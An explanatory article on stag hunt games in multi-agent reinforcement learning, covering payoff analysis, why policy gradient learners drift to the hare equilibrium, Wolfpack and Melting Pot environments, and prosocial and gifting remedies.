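# Stag hunt games in multi-agent reinforcement learning and Cooperative AI research

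## The stag hunt and why learning agents often settle for the hare

The stag hunt is a game in which two players each choose between a joint venture, which gives a large reward only if both take part, and a smaller reward that either can secure alone. The story comes from Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, in which one of a group of hunters waiting for a deer leaves his post because a hare has come within reach. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) treats the game as a prototype of the social contract. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, use it to study the narrower question of whether agents that each pursue their own reward reach the outcome that is best for all of them. The question also matters in Cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people. The agents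 often reach a worse outcome, and a two-by-two table of payoffs shows why.

### The payoffs and the two equilibria

*Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) uses the matrix below to motivate an algorithm for reaching the better outcome. The matrix is also the running example throughout. Two agents choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. The first number in each cell is the row agent's reward, and the second is the column agent's.

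| | Partner: stag | Partner: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, call a game a generalized stag hunt if its payoffs satisfy h > c ≥ m > g. Each agent gets h = 4 if both choose stag and m = 2 if both choose hare. If only one chooses stag, that agent gets g = 0 and the other gets c = 3. An agent that chooses hare therefore always gets at least m, while an agent that chooses stag gets h if its partner also chooses stag and g otherwise.

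A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing only its own. If both choose stag, an agent that switches to hare drops from 4 to 3, so joint stag is an equilibrium. If both choose hare, an agent that switches to stag drops from 2 to 0, so joint hare is also an equilibrium. The two outcomes in which the agents choose differently are not equilibria, because either agent would gain by switching to match the other.

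The better-known prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, in which both agents refuse to cooperate and do worse than if both had cooperated. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) distinguish two motives for refusing to cooperate. Greed is present when exploiting a cooperative partner yields more than cooperating with it (c > h), and fear when cooperating with an uncooperative partner yields less than also refusing (m > g). The prisoner's dilemma has both motives, while the stag hunt has only fear. Raising c from 3 to 5 in the running matrix would turn it into a prisoner's dilemma, since each agent would then prefer hare even when certain that its partner had chosen stag. With c at 3, an agent prefers hare only when it isn't confident enough that its partner will choose stag.

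### How sure an agent must be

Suppose an agent expects its partner to choose stag with probability p. On average stag then earns p × h + (1 − p) × g, and hare earns p × c + (1 − p) × m. In the running game these come to 4p and 2 + p. They are equal at the critical belief,

p* = (m − g) / (h + m − c − g) = 2/3.

An agent should choose stag if it thinks its partner is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Below that threshold, including at even odds, it should choose hare.

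The formula compares two possible losses. A player loses h − c (here 1) by choosing hare when the partner chooses stag, and m − g (here 2) by choosing stag when the partner chooses hare. The critical belief p* is m − g divided by the sum of the two losses, so stag hunts with quite different payoffs have the same p* if the ratio between these losses is the same.

Game theorists rank the equilibria in two ways, and the rankings can differ. Joint stag is the payoff-dominant equilibrium because it gives every agent a higher payoff than any other equilibrium does. Risk dominance, a concept from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, concerns uncertainty. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (Panageas and Piliouras, 2014) describes the risk-dominant action in a symmetric two-action game as the best response to a partner who picks uniformly at random. Hare is therefore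 risk-dominant when p* is above one half, and stag is when p* is below one half. (A footnote in Peysakhovich and Lerer reverses these two cases.) In the running game p* is 2/3, so hare is risk-dominant even though joint stag gives twice the payoff.

Hare is not risk-dominant in every stag hunt. Raising h from 4 to 6 in the running matrix lowers p* to 2/5, which makes stag the better choice even against a partner who chooses it only half the time. The stag hunt in the paper by Leibo and colleagues that introduced the hunting environment Wolfpack has h = 4, g = 0, c = 3 and m = 1. Its critical belief is exactly 1/2, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. Learning can lead to either equilibrium in such a game. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) used a stag hunt with the same critical belief. Most pairings of simulated agents, including the baseline pairing, settled on stag, but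 pairs of AI agents did not.

The critical belief p* also affects which equilibrium agents learn to play. Peysakhovich and Lerer consider agents that hold a belief about their partner, choose the better action given that belief, and then revise the belief towards what the partner did. If both start above p*, both choose stag, and seeing the other do so makes each more confident. If both start below it, both choose hare, and each becomes more confident that the other will continue to do so. If one starts above p* and the other below, the outcome depends on the learning rule. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. Equilibrium selection is the problem of which equilibrium agents reach, or should reach, when a game has several.

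### Learning from reward when the partner is learning too

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards without being shown the right action. The agent's policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely.

The simplest way to train several agents together is to have each one improve its own reward and treat the others as part of its environment. This approach, called independent learning, is sound when the other agents' policies are frozen. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points out that it stops being sound when all the agents are learning at once, because the environment then changes in response to the learner. In the stag hunt, each agent responds correctly to what its partner does now,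 but its response changes what the partner should do next.

Policy gradient methods shift an agent's action probabilities in the direction that raises its expected reward. In the stag hunt, a policy is a single number, the probability of choosing stag. The gradient for that number is the average payoff of stag minus the average payoff of hare. If the partner chooses stag with probability q, this difference is 3q − 2 in the running game. The agent therefore moves towards stag when q is above p* = 2/3 and towards hare when q is below it, whatever its own current probability.

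Christianos and colleagues explain the first step. At the start of training, a policy gradient agent has little reason to prefer any action, so its policy is close to uniform, and designers often add a bonus for randomness that keeps it there for a while. Against a partner who chooses stag half the time, stag earns 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 on average and hare earns 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5, so the agent shifts towards hare. Its partner has the same payoffs and shifts too, so each agent now faces a partner who is less likely to choose stag.

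The drift toward hare speeds up. Suppose two agents follow the exact gradient with a step size of 0.1, and both start with a stag probability of 0.5. The gradient there is −0.5, so both move to 0.45, where the gradient is −0.65. The next update takes them to 0.385, and later ones to about 0.30, 0.19, 0.05 and then zero. After six updates, neither agent ever chooses stag. Neither has misestimated its own reward, but each ends up with 2 when it could have had 4.

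### How often policy gradient finds the stag

Agents that happen to start with a strong leaning towards stag would escape this. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, put a limit on how often that luck can occur. Their Theorem 1 covers stag hunts in which h − c = ε(m − g) for some ε between 0 and 1, so that leaving a partner at the stag costs less than waiting for the stag alone. Each agent's starting probability of stag is a uniform random draw between 0 and 1. Policy gradient then reaches joint stag with probability at most

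1 − 1/(1 + ε)².

Putting the condition on ε into the formula for the critical belief gives p* = 1/(1 + ε). If both agents start below p*, both gradients point towards hare, and their probabilities of hunting stag keep falling. They can therefore learn to hunt stag only if at least one starts above p*. The chance that both start below it is p*², so the chance that they learn to hunt stag is at most 1 − p*².

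In the running game, ε is 1/2 and the theorem's bound is 5/9, or about 56%, which looks generous. The possible starting points form a unit square, with one agent's stag probability along each side. Both agents start above 2/3 in 1/9 of the square, and from there they certainly reach stag. Both start below 2/3 in 4/9 of it, and from there they certainly reach hare. In the remaining 4/9, one agent starts above 2/3 and the other below. The high starter's stag probability falls because its partner hunts stag too rarely, while the low starter's rises because its partner hunts stag often enough. The bound counts all of these mixed starts as successes, as if the low starter always rose above p* before the high starter fell below it.

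A separate calculation, not part of the theorem, shows where agents starting in the contested region end up if they take equally small steps at the same time. Each agent's distance from p*, counted as negative below p*, changes at a rate proportional to the other's. The difference between the two distances therefore shrinks, while their sum moves further from zero in whichever direction it started. The agents reach stag if their starting probabilities add up to more than 2p*, and hare if they add up to less. When p* is at least 1/2, the starting points that lead to stag form a triangle in one corner of the square, with an area of 2(1 − p*)². For the running game that is 2/9, or about 22%, well under half of what the theorem allows.

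The gap widens as the penalty for waiting alone grows. Tang and colleagues illustrate their game with h = 4, c = 3, m = 1 and g = −10, and also trained agents with other values of g.

| Payoffs (h, c, m, g) | Critical belief p* | Upper bound from the theorem | Share with equal small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 0 (running game) | 2/3 | 56% | 22% |
| 4, 3, 1, −5 | 6/7 | 27% | 4.1% |
| 4, 3, 1, −10 | 11/12 | 16% | 1.4% |
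| 4, 3, 1, −100 | 101/102 | 2.0% | 0.02% |

One remedy is to restart training until a run succeeds. Tang and colleagues infer from their bound that the number of restarts must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε. With equal small steps, it grows roughly as 1/ε² when ε is small. At g = −10, that means about 72 runs on average for one success, while the bound alone would permit as few as six or seven. Tang and colleagues instead propose training on randomly altered payoffs.

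Other learning rules put the boundary between the basins in a slightly different place in this game. Panageas and Piliouras computed the exact basins for the replicator dynamics, equations from evolutionary biology in which an action's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. These equations also describe learning. A 1997 theorem by Börgers and Sarin, restated by Garrido-Merchán, shows that a simple reinforcement rule follows them when its steps become very small. The stag hunt in the basin calculation has payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0 for h, c, m and g. The replicator equations depend only on the two losses, which are 1 and 2 in both this game and the running game, so the result carries over unchanged. Stag attracts 26.4% of starting points and hare 73.6%. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware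 Basin Entry*, measured a basin directly by running ordinary policy gradient from each point of a 21 × 21 grid over the unit square. It reached stag from 27.0% of them, though this share would change with the payoffs.

All these figures assume starting points spread evenly over the square, so they probably overstate how often agents reach stag. Random initial weights in a neural network usually give an agent a policy close to uniform, as Christianos and colleagues note, and the middle of the square lies inside the hare basin whenever p* is above one half. Noise can still lead such agents to stag, since real agents estimate the gradient from sampled rounds and may cross the boundary by chance. Tang and colleagues trained agents with proximal policy optimization, a widely used policy gradient method, at g = −5, −20, −50 and −100, with ten runs each. The agents rarely reached stag, and the rate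 fell as g did. Ten runs are too few to estimate a rate of a few per cent precisely, but the downward trend agrees with the theorem.

Noise that never stops works against stag in the long run. Garrido-Merchán analyses a rule in which one agent at a time reconsiders, usually taking the better action given what its partner is doing and occasionally the worse one. The example game has the same losses as the running matrix, 1 and 2, so the results apply to both. With frequent mistakes, the pair spends 26% of its time at joint stag and 43% at joint hare. With very rare mistakes, it spends 99.995% of its time at joint hare, wherever it began. Garrido-Merchán concludes that neither more data nor a larger network will close the gap, but this holds only in the very long run. At the lowest mistake rate in the example, a pair already at stag takes about 44,000 reconsiderations on average to leave, so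 the starting point can still determine the outcome of a training run of ordinary length.

The designer's choice of objective also affects whether agents settle on stag or hare. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) describes a stag hunt on a nine-by-nine grid in which agents must collect resources before they interact. The researchers varied how averse to risk the learners were. The less risk-averse pairs settled on stag, with team returns near 60, and the most risk-averse pairs settled on hare, with returns near 20. When the researchers made one partner's behaviour unreliable, the stag pairs lost much of their return, while the hare pairs kept most of theirs.

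## Wolfpack: a hunting game with stag hunt payoffs in some settings

In the matrix version of the stag hunt, an agent hunts by picking one of two actions. In 2017 Leibo and colleagues argued that real cooperation rarely works this way. People cooperate to varying degrees, by following a policy over time. They can often see what the other party has started to do before committing themselves, although neither side sees everything that matters. The researchers wanted a model with these features that kept the mixed motives of the matrix games, and Wolfpack was one of their two examples.

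### Sequential social dilemmas

The model starts from a Markov game, in which the agents' joint actions at each of many time steps change a shared state and give each agent a reward. Leibo and colleagues classify one set of policies as cooperative and another as defecting. They then define four payoffs, each an agent's expected total reward over the whole game, with later rewards counting for less. An agent gets R if both cooperate, P if both defect, S if it cooperates while its partner defects, and T if it defects while its partner cooperates. These correspond to h, m, g and c, respectively, in the running game.

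A Markov game is a sequential social dilemma if, from some starting state, the payoffs meet these conditions:

- R > P and R > S, so mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection and better than cooperating alone.
- 2R > T + S, so mutual cooperation is also better than taking turns at exploiting each other.
- P > S (fear), T > R (greed), or both.

The signs of fear and greed determine the type of game. The chicken and prisoner's dilemma payoffs below are the standard examples that Leibo and colleagues give.

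| Game | R | P | S | T | Fear (P − S) | Greed (T − R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt (running game) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Chicken is the reverse of the stag hunt, with greed but no fear. The critical belief p* depends on the sizes of the two motives, not only on their signs.

### Two wolves and one prey

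Wolfpack puts two learning agents, the wolves, on a grid with a third player, the prey. A wolf captures the prey by touching it. If the other wolf is outside the capture radius, a set distance around the prey, the capturing wolf gets a reward, r_lone, and its partner gets nothing. If both wolves are inside the radius, each gets a higher reward, r_team. The rule is based on the idea that scavengers may take the carcass from a lone wolf, while two wolves can guard it. Capturing the prey alone therefore corresponds to hunting the hare, and capturing it together corresponds to hunting the stag, even though the wolves chase the same animal in both cases.

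Each wolf learns independently using a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-term reward of each action. The wolf takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes acts at random to explore. The rate of random action falls from 100% to 10% during training. The network has two hidden layers of 32 units, which is tiny by current standards. Its input is a colour image of 16 by 21 pixels showing the wolf's surroundings, mostly what lies ahead. The wolf has eight actions, such as stepping, turning and standing still. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

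Leibo and colleagues measured cooperation as the average number of wolves inside the radius at each capture. A value of 1 means that the wolves always hunt alone, and 2 means that every capture is joint. The average rose when the researchers raised r_team relative to r_lone or enlarged the radius. Part of the radius effect may come from how captures are counted, since a larger radius includes partners that just happen to be nearby. But the wolves did learn to coordinate, in two ways. Some found each other first and then hunted the prey together. In other cases, one wolf found the prey and waited beside it until its partner arrived.

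### From episodes to a payoff matrix

The rewards r_lone and r_team are not themselves the payoffs R, P, S and T, which depend on what happens over a whole episode. The researchers had to estimate those payoffs by experiment:

1. They trained wolves under different combinations of capture radius and team reward.
2. They labelled the policies from settings with a large radius and team reward as cooperative, and those from settings with a small radius and team reward as defecting.
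3. They drew one policy of each kind for each of two players and matched them against each other, with each match lasting one episode.
4. They entered the rewards in the matching cells of a two-by-two table, and repeated the draw until the averages settled.

The result is an empirical payoff matrix, which treats the choice between two trained policies as a single move. Across the settings tested, Wolfpack produced stag hunts, chicken games and prisoner's dilemmas, so it is a stag hunt only for some combinations of radius and reward. Leibo and colleagues describe their main result as finding prisoner's dilemmas in both of their environments.

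The classification also depends on which policies are chosen to represent cooperation and defection. Because cooperativeness comes in degrees, researchers must choose cut-offs on some measure of behaviour, and a policy between the cut-offs belongs to neither set. In Wolfpack, the labels came from the training conditions, so a "cooperative" wolf is one trained where joint hunting earned a high reward, whether or not it is good at joint hunting.

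Hunters' skill could change which type of game they play under the same rules, as a small change to the running game shows. Suppose two agents who both choose stag catch it only with probability k, and otherwise get 0. Joint stag then gives each agent 4k on average. With k at 0.8, the game is still a stag hunt, but p* rises from 2/3 to 10/11. Once k falls below 3/4, joint stag gives less than the 3 that an agent gets by choosing hare against a stag partner, and the matrix is a prisoner's dilemma as long as k stays above 1/2.

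Intuitive labels can also be wrong. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) applied a similar test to environments from Melting Pot, a DeepMind suite for evaluating groups of learning agents. Two environments about shared resources passed, but a mushroom-gathering game failed because the group earned most when one player defected. Even a purely selfish agent did best by picking the supposedly prosocial mushrooms.

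Researchers still use this approach. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mapping from labelled policies to empirical payoffs. *OpenSocialJax* (2026), a benchmark for agents built on large language models, uses a version for many players. In that version, fear means that defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating when few others cooperate, and greed means that it does so when many cooperate.

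### Learning how to hunt together

Leibo and colleagues also varied the agents and compared Wolfpack with their other environment, Gathering, in which two players collect apples worth 1 each. A player can fire a beam at its rival, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Firing earns nothing directly, but removing the rival leaves the shooter alone with the apples. The researchers counted frequent firing as defection. Players fired more when apples were scarce.

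In both games, agents defected less when they learned from a larger stored batch of experience, a million steps instead of 100,000. The researchers suggest that extra experience of the other agent helps wolves coordinate and apple collectors dodge the beam. Agents in both games defected more when they gave more weight to future rewards. This is easy to explain in Gathering, where removing a rival brings rewards only later, but it is more surprising in Wolfpack, where one might expect patience to help a wolf wait for its partner.

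Agents with larger networks defected less in Wolfpack and more in Gathering. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the harder policy to learn being cooperation in Wolfpack but defection in Gathering. A lone wolf can ignore its partner, while a wolf that hunts jointly must adjust to where its partner is. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples peacefully while paying little attention to its rival, but it must aim to hit a moving rival with its beam. Both games can have prisoner's dilemma payoffs, so an analysis based only on the payoff matrix would not distinguish them.

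The difficulty of joint hunting is therefore a separate obstacle from doubt about the partner. In a matrix game, an agent can carry out either action as soon as it chooses to. A learning agent has to discover how to hunt jointly while learning whether doing so is worthwhile, and its early attempts mostly fail, so it may give up on the stag even if its partner is willing to cooperate.

*Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence. It adapts a grid version of the stag hunt, related to one used by Peysakhovich and Lerer, in which two agents move on a five-by-five board. Each agent gets 25 if they reach the stag together, 2 for reaching a plant (the hare), and −1 for meeting the stag alone. These payoffs make p* only 3/26, or about 12%. By the usual definition, joint stag is therefore risk-dominant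 by a wide margin, although the paper gives that label to joint hare.

Yasir and colleagues trained pairs of independent learners in eight versions of this game. The versions differed in whether the agents and the stag started in fixed or random places, and whether the stag moved towards the nearest agent or at random. In five versions, the pairs learned to hunt the stag much of the time. In the other three, all with a randomly moving stag, their combined reward rarely rose above 4, the value of two hares. Two agents that always caught the stag would have earned 50. Training twelve times as long, with a search for better learning settings, made no difference.

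The agents could learn to hunt together in those three versions. The researchers trained new pairs with no reward for the hare and a small penalty for each step. When they restored the original rewards, the pairs kept hunting together and earned far more than two hares were worth. Empirical payoff matrices built from the two kinds of policy had stag hunt payoffs in all three versions, with p* between roughly 10% and 19%. At the agents' level of skill, stag was therefore the better choice except with a partner very unlikely to hunt it.

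As a baseline, Yasir and colleagues trained a single policy that controlled both agents and maximised their combined reward. It also did poorly in the same three versions, which suggests that they are hard even without uncertainty about a partner. The researchers attribute the difficulty to the environment's randomness, but the exact cause is less clear, because pairs did learn to hunt in one version where the stag both started and moved at random.

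### Stag hunts in Melting Pot and later environments

*Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (2020) rebuilt Wolfpack to test teamwork with unfamiliar agents, using ready-made teammates and prey trained to escape. DeepMind's later work on stag hunts went into Melting Pot, which Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues presented in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021). To test how agents behave with new partners, the researchers train them together in an environment and then place them among a "background population" of agents they did not train with.

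In the suite's Stag Hunt in the Matrix, eight players collect stag and hare tokens. When one player hits another with a beam, both receive rewards from a matrix with h = 4, g = 0 and c = m = 2. The tokens a player carries set its mix of strategies, so a player with three stag tokens and one hare token counts as choosing stag with probability 3/4. If two such players meet, each receives 2.75. A player can try to watch what others collect before confronting them.

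The matrix has a p* of 1/2, but the game's other rules add a risk to hunting stag. The player with the smaller reward leaves the game for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps. With these payoffs, that player always has the larger share of stag tokens, so a stag hunter who meets a hare hunter loses time as well as reward.

The table shows the average reward per tested agent for three learning algorithms, A3C, OPRE and V-MPO. In each pair of numbers, the first is for agents trained on their own reward and the second is for agents trained on the group's average reward. The last column gives a rough upper limit, the reward of an agent trained directly on the test.

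| Partners | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO | Trained on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar agents from training | 29.8 / 26.0 | 29.5 / 41.6 | 26.8 / 25.4 | – |
| Seven stag hunters | 34.2 / 20.9 | 34.1 / 16.4 | 29.8 / 18.1 | 65.9 |
| Seven hare hunters | 28.6 / 6.6 | 26.4 / 2.4 | 20.8 / 3.7 | 54.4 |
| Six agents that hunt stag until a partner plays hare | 39.3 / 24.0 | 40.4 / 27.7 | 33.0 / 25.7 | 53.8 |

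Among seven stag hunters, where the right response is to hunt stag too, the best agents earned about half of the possible reward. OPRE agents trained on the group's reward scored highest of all the agents with familiar partners and lowest with hare hunters. Leibo and colleagues explained in 2021 that such agents had learned only to cooperate, which left them open to exploitation. That fits the results with hare hunters but can't explain the low scores among stag hunters. One possible reason for those scores is that an agent rewarded for the whole group's success may learn to leave the work to others, a problem the researchers raise elsewhere in the paper. Each algorithm had only one training run per environment, so small differences mean little.

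The ranking changed in the next release, *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), which split the game into an eight-player version and a repeated two-player version. Both players now leave the game briefly after each encounter, for 50 steps with eight players and 5 steps with two, so the stag hunter is no longer the only one to lose that time. Agents trained on the group's reward performed best in the stag hunt environments this time, although they still did worse than selfish agents across the whole suite. The release also changed the tests and parts of the learning algorithms, so it isn't possible to say which change reversed the result.

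Recent work has extended both the games and the test design. *SocialJax* (2025) includes a mining game in which selfish agents tend to dig for iron, while cooperative agents mine gold together. *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026) uses a grid with many hunters, where a stag hunt succeeds only if a minimum number of them reach the animal together. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a plain matrix game with the running game's payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, repeated for 20 rounds. The goal is a lasting convention of joint stag hunting rather than a single success. The paper's main objective gives both agents the same reward at the end, which removes the fear of being the only one to hunt the stag.

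Other researchers have moved from small networks trained on one game to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) separates an environment from its background population, as Melting Pot does. *OpenSocialJax* also varies the layout and hidden rules of each environment, so an agent must work out which game it is playing while learning how the others behave.

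## Prosocial learners: training an agent on its partner's reward too

In most of these experiments, the researchers set the training of every agent. A designer who releases an agent among other people's agents has less control. Peysakhovich and Lerer asked what that designer can do if the environment resembles a stag hunt. The partner also learns from experience, but the designer can change only one of the two learners. Their answer was to train that agent partly on its partner's reward:

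(1 − α) × own reward + α × partner's reward.

The weight α is the agent's prosociality. At 0 the agent is selfish, at 0.5 it weighs both rewards equally, and at 1 it ignores its own. The designer still wants a high reward for their own agent, counted in the game's original payoffs, so they don't have to be altruistic to train it this way.

### How sharing lowers the critical belief

If both agents choose the same action, they get the same reward, so mixing the two rewards changes nothing. The other two outcomes do change. An agent that hunts stag alone gets g while its partner gets c, so it now values that outcome at (1 − α)g + αc. Taking the hare while the partner hunts stag is worth (1 − α)c + αg. In the running game with α = 0.5, both come to 1.5. Stag and hare are then equally good when

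p × h + (1 − p) × [(1 − α)g + αc] = p × [(1 − α)c + αg] + (1 − p) × m,

which gives

p*(α) = [(m − g) − α(c − g)] / (h + m − c − g).

The denominator is the same as for a selfish agent, and the numerator falls as α rises. In the running game, the formula reduces to p* = 2/3 − α. At α = 0.5 the critical belief is 1/6, so the agent will hunt stag with a partner who does so only one time in five. At α = 2/3 the critical belief reaches zero and stag becomes weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than hare for this agent and is better whenever the partner has some chance of choosing stag. In general, the critical belief reaches zero at α = (m − g)/(c − g).

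Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that the basin of attraction of joint stag grows with either agent's prosociality. If one agent is prosocial enough, joint stag is the only outcome that attracts learners that start with some uncertainty. The partner can be entirely selfish, because its best reply to a reliable stag hunter is to hunt stag too.

The theorem gives a weaker result for the game in the paper's matrix experiments, where h = 2, c = m = 1 and g varies. In that game, stag becomes weakly dominant only at α = 1, when the agent no longer cares about its own reward. Setting α to 0.5 only halves p*, for example from 3/4 to 3/8 when g is −2. In any generalized stag hunt, α = 0.5 brings p* below one half, because this requires only that h exceeds m. Stag is then risk-dominant for the prosocial agent, but both agents can still end up playing hare if the partner starts out strongly inclined towards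 it.

The proof doesn't depend on the preprint's reversed footnote about risk dominance, and the two-page version published in 2018 omits that footnote.

### One prosocial agent with a selfish partner

Two selfish agents that started with a stag probability of 0.5 in the running game, with a step size of 0.1, stopped choosing stag within six updates. If one of them instead has α = 0.5, its stag probability rises at once, from 0.5 to 0.6 and then to about 0.69. The selfish partner's probability first falls, from 0.5 to 0.43, because the prosocial agent doesn't yet choose stag often enough for stag to be the partner's better choice. Once the prosocial agent's probability passes 2/3, the partner's starts to rise. After eleven updates both always choose stag, and the designer's agent earns 4 instead of 2.

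The earlier calculation with equally small steps extends to this case. The agents learn to play stag if their starting probabilities of playing it add up to more than the sum of their critical beliefs.

| Agents in the running game | Critical beliefs | Starting points that lead to stag |
|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 2/3 and 2/3 | 22% |
| One prosocial (α = 0.5) | 1/6 and 2/3 | 65% |
| Both prosocial (α = 0.5) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 94% |

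In their matrix experiment, Peysakhovich and Lerer trained 300 pairs of policy gradient agents for 400 rounds and looked at the last 50. Pairs hunted stag less often when the penalty for hunting it alone was larger, and more often when the agents were prosocial. Prosociality did not guarantee success, as expected if it only halves p*. Pairs with one prosocial agent did almost as well as pairs with two. The table shows a wider gap, but it spreads the starting points evenly. In the running example, pairs that start near even odds learn to hunt stag whether one or both agents are prosocial.

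### Larger groups

The same researchers then placed five agents on a network. Each agent chose one action per round, played it against all its neighbours and received the average payoff. On a star network, where four outer agents are connected only to a central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group hunted stag. On a fully connected network, a single prosocial agent had little influence.

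The payoffs from the running example show why. An outer agent on the star faces only the central agent, so it should hunt stag as soon as the central agent does so reliably. On the full network, each selfish agent has four neighbours. If one of them is prosocial and always hunts stag, the other three must hunt stag with probability above 5/9 for stag to be the better choice. Without the prosocial agent, the threshold is 2/3.

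Prosociality failed more clearly in the weak-link game. Five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5, and each receives A times the lowest effort in the group, minus its own effort. Any common effort level is an equilibrium, and the best one has everyone at 5. The experiments varied A and the number of prosocial agents, whose training reward included the group's average reward. Even with a high A and all five agents prosocial, groups coordinated poorly.

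One reason may be that all players already receive the same benefit from the lowest effort, so giving weight to the others' rewards doesn't increase that benefit. Prosociality only makes an agent's own effort count for less in its reward. At α = 0.5, one unit of effort counts as 0.6 units, which is equivalent to multiplying A by 5/3. An agent still gains nothing by raising its effort while another player's effort is lower.

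### Grid games and Pong

To see whether the matrix results hold in longer games, Peysakhovich and Lerer built a version of Pong and three two-agent games on a five-by-five grid.

- In Markov Stag Hunt, a stag moves towards the nearest agent. Both agents get 5 if they step on it together, while an agent that does so alone pays a penalty. Each of two plants, the equivalent of the hare, is worth 1.
- In Harvest, an agent gets 1 for picking a young plant. If either agent picks a mature plant, both get 2. Waiting is the equivalent of stag, and the risk is that the partner picks the plant early.
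- In Escalation, both agents get 1 each time they step together onto a lit square, after which a neighbouring square lights up. If one breaks the streak, the other pays a penalty proportional to its length.
- In Escalation Pong, both players get 1 for every hit. A player who misses the ball costs the other an amount that grows with the number of hits so far.

The agents in the grid games used convolutional networks, which process the board as an image, and trained by policy gradient for 200,000 episodes, or 500,000 in Escalation. The Pong agents learned from screen pixels over 380,000 games. For each type of game, the researchers compared the designer's agent across pairs with zero, one or two prosocial agents.

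Prosociality generally raised the agent's own payoff, and greater risk generally lowered it. In the two Escalation games, the payoff changed smoothly with both, because agents can cooperate for a shorter or longer streak. In Harvest and Markov Stag Hunt, the payoff was closer to all or nothing. Prosociality helped least in Markov Stag Hunt and in the riskiest version of Harvest.

A single prosocial agent helped in Harvest but did little in Markov Stag Hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer attribute the difference to what agents encounter while they still move almost at random. In Harvest, they often come across mature plants, and if one agent waits, the other can easily learn to wait too. In Markov Stag Hunt, the stag follows one agent, and the hunt succeeds only if the other wanders onto it at the same moment. The agent being chased usually meets the stag alone and is penalized. Its partner gains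 nothing from this, so even a prosocial agent learns to stay away. With two prosocial agents, the partner also has a reason to approach, because joining spares the first agent the penalty.

In another version of the game, the stag ran away from the agents. They almost never reached it together during exploration, so they never learned to hunt it. Changing the reward therefore can't replace the experience of a successful joint hunt. The same difficulty had already appeared in Wolfpack.

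### When prosociality is costly

A prosocial agent can be worse off if the game is not a stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma version of the running game, with c = 5, an agent with α = 0.5 prefers stag whatever its partner does, while a selfish partner prefers hare. The prosocial agent gets 0 every round and its partner gets 5, whereas two selfish agents would get 2 each. A designer who can't tell which game the agent will face therefore takes a risk by training it to be prosocial, and Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend conditional cooperation in such cases.

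The partner must also be able to learn. Against a fixed partner who hunts stag one time in five, an agent with α = 0.5 hunts stag and earns 0.8 on average, while a selfish agent hunts hare and earns 2.2. The early losses are worthwhile only if they change the partner's behaviour.

A third problem is that in larger environments, an agent's actions often have little effect on its partner's reward. Adding that reward to the training signal then mostly adds noise, which slows learning. Peysakhovich and Lerer also avoid values of α above 0.5, because an agent with a higher α might give up more reward than its partner gains. At 0.5 or below, an agent sacrifices its own reward only when this raises the pair's total reward.

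### Gifts and guilt as alternatives

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, object that prosocial rewards require someone with the power to impose them on the agents. This objection is stronger when both agents must be prosocial than when a designer changes only their own agent. In the researchers' alternative, every agent stays selfish but can give part of its reward to its partner. Giving always lowers the giver's reward, so gifts don't change the game's equilibria and should disappear as training proceeds. The researchers argue that early gifts reduce the risk of hunting alone.

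They used the 2017 payoffs of 2, 1 and 1 with three values of g and gifts of 10, and ran each setting 1,024 times. Their agents were deep Q-networks, as in Wolfpack.

| Payoff for hunting alone (g) | Selfish p* | p* at α = 0.5 | Runs reaching stag, no gifts | Runs reaching stag, with gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 7/8 | 7/16 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 11/12 | 11/24 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

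Gifts helped when hunting stag alone carried a heavy penalty and hurt slightly when it didn't. In nearly four-fifths of the runs with gifts, the agents still failed to learn to hunt stag together.

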